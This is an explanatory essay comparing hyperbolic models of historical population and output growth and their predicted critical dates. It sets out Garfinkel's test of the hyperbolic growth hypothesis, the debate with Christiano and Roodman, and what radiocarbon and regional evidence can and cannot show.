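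The historical record can't show whether machines can take the place of those researchers. Every earlier increase in their number came from adding people, who could do every task that research then required and brought different experiences to it. A million copies of one AI system might be better than a million people at sharing what they know, or they might keep having the same ideas. Sandberg therefore thinks long-run data probably can't support or refute models of an intelligence explosion.

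The critical dates in von Foerster's and Roodman's equations depend on how quickly people turned inventions into output and more people, so they would not apply to a loop restored by machines. A loop that runs through chips and software would have its own pace and its own B, and would start only when machines could do enough of the research. An explosion around 2047 would therefore not confirm the mechanism behind Roodman's date.

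## What the models share, where they differ, and what the data can tell apart

The table compares the main models, starting with those whose critical dates have passed.

| Model | What grows | Mechanism | Data | Critical date or forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's hyperbola | World output | None proposed | 2 million BCE to 2000 | 2004 | No explosion |
| Korotayev and colleagues | World output | Population, technology and surplus output raise one another | 1 to 1973 | 2005 | Output grew by about 4% a year in that decade |
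| Kremer's simple model | Population | More people make more inventions | 1 million BCE to 1990 | About 2023 | Growth of 0.9% a year and falling |
| Von Foerster and his students | Population | Larger groups cooperate better | 1 to 1958 | November 2026 | About 8.3 billion people |
| Panov's milestones | Rate of events | Each advance speeds up the next | 20 events | 2004 or 2027 | 2004 has passed; new milestones are hard to count |
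| Modis–Kurzweil milestones | Rate of events | Each advance speeds up the next | 27 events | 2029 | Still ahead |
| Kurzweil | Computing power | Better computers help to design the next ones | Twentieth century | Singularity in 2045, without an infinity | Still ahead |
| Roodman | World output | Output pays for people, skills, capital and technology | 10,000 BCE to 2019 | 2047, ± 16 years | 2.9% growth in 2019, against 6.5% on the curve |
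| Johansen and Sornette | Population, output, share prices | Population raises its own limit | Year 0 to 1998 (population) | 2052, ± 10 years | Newer data gave later dates |
| Bellina and colleagues | Milestones, population, output | New things combine old ones | Four series | 2016 to 2084 | Population and output are growing more slowly than the curves |
| Hanson's growth modes | World output | New ways of producing replace old ones | 2 million BCE to 2000 | A new mode, perhaps this century | None yet |
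| Kapitza | Population | The length of human life limits a hyperbola | Historical estimates | Levels off near 14 billion | Figure for 2026 about 7% too high |
| Jones | Population and income | Kremer's loop, but parents choose family size | 25,000 BCE to 2000 | Population growth peaks in 2025 | The real peak came about 60 years earlier |
| Modis's bell curve | Rate of events | Complexity follows an S-curve | 28 events | Slowdown from about 1990 | By his count, the next milestone came ten years early |
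| Bettencourt and colleagues | City population | Social contact makes larger cities more productive | Cities compared in one year | Innovations needed ever more often | Matches New York's growth spurts |
| Solomonoff | Machine researchers | Machines improve the computers they run on | Assumed constants | Infinity 4 to 21 years after machines match human researchers | Machines do only part of the research |

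Every critical date up to November 2026 has passed without an explosion. The later dates haven't been ruled out yet, but this is weak evidence for them, because a hyperbola fitted to a series always reaches infinity after the last observation.

### A growth rate that rises with size

Most of the models assume that the growth rate rises as the population or economy gets larger. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth rates in De Long's figures rise roughly in proportion to the size of the world economy and population. In Hanson's growth modes, the rate rises only when one mode replaces another.

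The models differ in what they assume will keep growing. A population model requires families to keep having more children, whereas an output model requires only that a richer world keep producing more inventions. Interpretations of the infinity also differ. Roodman takes it to mean instability, Johansen and Sornette a crisis or change of regime, and Korotayev the start of a slowdown. Historical data can't distinguish between these interpretations, because all three are based on much the same curve for the past.

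Historical data could in principle show whether growth accelerated smoothly or in steps. A smooth acceleration lasting twelve thousand years would be a reason to expect more, but there is no such trend to extend if growth sped up only once or twice, for reasons particular to those times.

### Garfinkel's test

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, an informal study from 2020, Ben Garfinkel tested what he called the Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis. It holds that from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century, the growth rate of total output tended to rise in proportion to the size of the economy. He compared this with a single lasting increase in the growth rate in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. Roodman had mostly compared hyperbolic growth with a constant growth rate throughout history, which is much easier to reject.

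Garfinkel regressed the growth rate of population on its size, as Kremer had done, but began in 10,000 BCE and added later dates one at a time. The scale effect B depended heavily on which data he used:

| Data | Estimate of B |
|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE to 1700, all intervals equal | Between about −0.2 and 0.5 |
| Ending at most dates before the Industrial Revolution, longer intervals count more | Significantly above 0 but below 1 |
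| The same, without 10,000 to 5000 BCE | Not significantly above 0 |
| Kremer's regressions on the full record | About 1 |

Without the industrial era, the data are inconsistent with a B of 1 but consistent with exponential growth. The evidence for a positive B in the earlier data comes mostly from one interval, 10,000 to 5000 BCE. Kremer's and HYDE's population estimates for 5000 BCE differ almost fourfold, and Garfinkel traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in an older book.

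Adding the industrial era raises the estimate of B, but Garfinkel argues that this doesn't help choose between the hypotheses. If population had not grown at all before 1700 and had then grown by a steady 2 percent a year, the same regression would also give a B significantly above zero. The regression mainly detects that the growth rate rose and stayed high.

The population in 1 CE matters almost as much as the one in 5000 BCE. Kremer's series puts it at 170 million, which implies that average growth rose from 0.037 percent a year between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE to 0.061 percent between 1 and 1500 CE. HYDE's best estimate is 232 million. With that figure, and Kremer's for 10,000 BCE and 1500 CE, growth would have been about 0.04 percent a year in both periods.

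### Replies from defenders of a smooth trend

In his reply to Garfinkel, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the figures for 1 to 1500 are too unreliable to show an acceleration. But he pointed out that discarding them also removes some of the main evidence against a smooth hyperbolic trend, because they show slower growth than a hyperbola would.

Christiano also thinks the period before 1500 should count for less. He expects the time before the next acceleration to depend on how fast the economy is already growing, so he measures history in doublings instead of years. The five centuries from 1500 to 2000 are only about 4 percent of the time since 10,000 BCE, but they contain about seven of the fourteen doublings in Roodman's output series. Growth clearly accelerated during those centuries, and a series of steady exponentials fits them badly.

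A third argument is that three separate exponentials, like Hanson's formulas, have extra constants that help them fit the data. Christiano thinks people take the three periods seriously mainly because of a popular belief in two great revolutions, a belief that may rest on evidence no better than the population figures.

Garfinkel answered that a change from farming to industry need not look like a sum of exponentials. New methods spread unevenly, and part of the population growth after 1500 came from a biological accident, the arrival of maize and potatoes from the Americas in the Old World. His answer is plausible, but it makes his alternative harder to test, since almost any curve after 1500 would fit it.

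In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman objected mainly that Garfinkel concentrated on rejecting a B of 1, although any B above zero leads to a singularity. Garfinkel agreed that whether B is above zero was the more important question. Roodman also asked for an explicit account of the random errors. Without one, he wrote, even the Manhattan skyline could serve as a model of history, because every mismatch could be attributed to error. Garfinkel then proposed that, given accurate data from 5000 BCE to 1700 and a realistic treatment of chance, a B significantly below 0.5 would count against the hypothesis. His own regression doesn't meet those conditions, because the data are poor and he used ordinary errors.

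Roodman considers it plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, but says he knows of no simple equations that produce a series of them. His paper lists many models of a single transition, most of which include two ways of producing, such as farming and manufacturing. One, by Gary Becker, Kevin Murphy and Robert Tamura, allows an economy to settle at either a low or a high income, and luck helps determine whether it reaches the high one.

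*A note on historical economic growth*, which responds to the debate, calls the past data a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with accelerating growth. Garfinkel considers the two accounts at least comparably plausible. He adds that even if past growth came in distinct transitions, another could follow. He thinks someone who knew only that growth had jumped twice should put the chance of at least one more jump above 50 percent. That estimate gives no date and assumes the two jumps are examples of something that can happen again.

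### Was the Industrial Revolution a separate transition?

Garfinkel leans towards distinct transitions mainly because of evidence from outside the long-run series. He says most prominent economic historians describe the Industrial Revolution as a change in how growth worked. In Robert Allen's account, as Garfinkel summarises it, expanding trade made English wages unusually high, which gave employers a strong reason to replace workers with machines, and England had cheap coal to power them.

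Population also has trouble explaining why the Industrial Revolution happened where it did. China had roughly 30 times as many people as Britain and was about as advanced, yet most of the important inventions came from Britain. Large differences between countries persist today. For much of its history, South Korea may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea, which suggests that institutions can hold back growth whatever the size of the population.

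Earlier growth also had different sources. Farming societies grew largely by clearing land, spreading new crops and expanding markets. Nearly all their energy came from plants, which fed people and animals or served as fuel, so energy use per person was hard to raise. Garfinkel argues that Kremer's argument leaves something out. If the easiest inventions come first, it implies that the hunter-gatherers of 10,000 BCE would have innovated faster than people do today if they had been as numerous. Roodman replied that economists usually count institutions and culture as part of technology, and that more people can try out more ways of organising a society. Garfinkel still doubts that institutions accumulate in the way that inventions do.

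Christiano was not persuaded by a long list of differences between farming and industrial societies. He argued that if many separate things affect growth and change at different times, their combined effect should be fairly smooth, with a jump only if something made them change together. Garfinkel replied that they did change within a few centuries, and that historians see causal links between many of them, though he didn't find those explanations fully satisfying.

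They also disagreed about whether Europe was already exceptional before industrialisation. Christiano cited estimates that its population grew by about 60 percent between 1000 and 1500 and again between 1500 and 1700, the second time at about 0.24 percent a year. But McEvedy and Jones's estimates show China's population doubling between 1000 and 1200, or growing 0.35 percent a year, and no industrial revolution followed. Christiano replied that China might still have industrialised a few centuries later. In a model like Roodman's, random variation can easily shift the date of industrialisation by 500 years, so even a highly contingent Industrial Revolution can fit a smooth trend.

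### Nielsen's claim that there was no take-off

Nielsen (2015), in *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years*, takes the opposite position to Garfinkel, arguing that population grew hyperbolically nearly all the time and so was never stagnant and never took off. He identifies three periods of hyperbolic growth (10,000 to 500 BCE, 500 to 1200 CE, and 1400 to 1950 CE), with transitions between them.

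If B is 1, one divided by the population falls by the same amount every year. The next table uses Kremer's series to check this. It divides one billion by the population and shows how much the result falls per century.

| Period | Fall per century |
|---|---|
| 10,000 to 5000 BCE | 1.0 |
| 5000 BCE to 1 CE | 3.9 |
| 1 to 1500 | 0.24 |
| 1500 to 1700 | 0.36 |
| 1700 to 1800 | 0.53 |
| 1800 to 1900 | 0.50 |

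The last two figures are nearly equal, so world population shows no break from hyperbolic growth around 1800. This supports Nielsen's view of the Industrial Revolution. Over the whole record, however, the figures vary sixteenfold, so a single hyperbola fits poorly. Nielsen therefore fits each period separately, but his model then needs as many constants as a series of exponentials.

Population data are also an incomplete test of an industrial take-off, because much of the economic growth after 1820 was a rise in income per person, which had grown only slowly until then.

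### Why one history can't settle the question

Kremer's 37 intervals provide fewer than 37 separate tests of his theory, because they all come from a single world and neighbouring intervals aren't independent. Additional population datasets add little evidence, because their compilers reuse one another's estimates.

Even error-free data would contain only one Industrial Revolution, which could be interpreted as either an unusually large random shock to a smooth trend or a distinct transition in how the economy works. To measure how large such shocks usually are, researchers would need many histories that started from similar conditions.

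The smooth trend can also look more reliable in hindsight than it was. Alexander writes that an ancient Egyptian or Roman economist could have extended the trend and predicted an infinity around the early twenty-first century, but a hyperbola with B = 1 that passes through Kremer's figures of 4 million people in 10,000 BCE and 170 million in 1 CE reaches infinity in about 240 CE.

Models with different mechanisms fit the record equally well because they lead to the same equation. Von Foerster's coalitions, Kremer's inventors and the pairs of people in Bellina and colleagues' model all give B = 1 for population. We can estimate B and the critical date from a growth curve, but not which of these feedbacks produced the growth. Bellina and colleagues note that the theory mostly describes the pattern, and that researchers often apply the same equation to systems that behave very differently.

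To separate the mechanisms, researchers have to test their other predictions. Kremer's fuller model implied that population growth would fall once incomes rose well above subsistence, as it did, while von Foerster's equation included nothing that would make it fall.

### Archaeological and regional evidence

Regions that developed separately are the closest thing we have to repeated runs of history. Kremer, for example, compared five regions that rising seas had cut off from one another, but he had population densities only for about 1500, so he couldn't track how growth in each region changed over time.

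Radiocarbon dates can provide such a series. Larger populations leave more charcoal, bone and other datable material, so the number of dated finds from each period gives a rough measure of population, after a correction for older material lost to decay or destruction. Zahid, Robinson and Kelly, in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, applied this method to 7,900 dates from Wyoming and Colorado. Between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, the forager population there grew by an average of 0.041 percent a year, doubling about every 1,700 years. Farming societies in Europe grew at about the same rate.

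At that rate, a population grows about eighteenfold in 7,000 years. Over the same period, it would only double on von Foerster's hyperbola and quadruple on a hyperbola with Roodman's B of 0.55 and critical date of 2047. The growth rate would also more than double on both curves. If steady growth was typical of the whole world, technology improved at much the same pace even as the population grew many times larger, which contradicts Kremer's model.

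There are reasons for caution, however. People had reached the Americas fairly recently, so some of the early growth may reflect the settlement of empty land. The population of Wyoming and Colorado then levelled off and declined between 6,000 and 3,000 years ago, which didn't happen across North America as a whole. Zahid and colleagues found support in estimates of world population that don't use radiocarbon, but these come from the compilers of HYDE and have margins of error of up to 100 percent for the earliest dates.

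Even accurate data would show large swings around the average. In the Wyoming and Colorado record, the population often grew or shrank over a century at more than ten times the long-term rate. Zahid and colleagues calculate that an increase from 4.11 to 4.15 births per woman would have doubled the long-term rate. They conclude that something kept births and deaths closely balanced, and suggest it was the global climate or human biology.

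The radiocarbon studies that Garfinkel reviewed often show a short burst of growth, followed by a flat or falling population. The researchers usually link the burst to the start of intensive farming. Christiano objected that random shocks to a smoothly accelerating population would produce similar bursts, and that a change in how people live can alter how much datable material each person leaves behind. Garfinkel estimated about a one-in-three chance that these data are almost useless for choosing between the two accounts.

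Roe and Hinz (2024) extend the method to more of the world in *Estimating the prevalance of post-agricultural population declines through the global radiocarbon record*. They combine two large open databases to estimate how often populations declined after farming began, and to find out whether such declines were a normal consequence of early farming or depended on local conditions. Frequent declines would mean that a smooth world total can hide many separate booms and collapses, though they wouldn't show whether the total was hyperbolic.

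Garfinkel had also hoped to use genetic estimates of past population. A commenter explained that these measure effective population size, a statistic related to genetic diversity. It can fall while the number of people rises, for instance if one group with better farming replaces another. Garfinkel accepted that such data probably can't show how the total population changed.

For recent centuries, the richest economies offer better evidence than world totals because they can't grow mainly by copying more advanced countries. Roodman therefore used French income per person. But a single country still depends on foreign ideas, and choosing one that is rich today biases the data toward successful growth.

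Productivity records for individual crafts might also show whether invention was already speeding up before the Industrial Revolution made it visible in total output. The economic historian Anton Howes points out in the discussion of Garfinkel's study that a great improvement in manufacturing in 1300 would hardly have changed total output, because most of the economy was farming.
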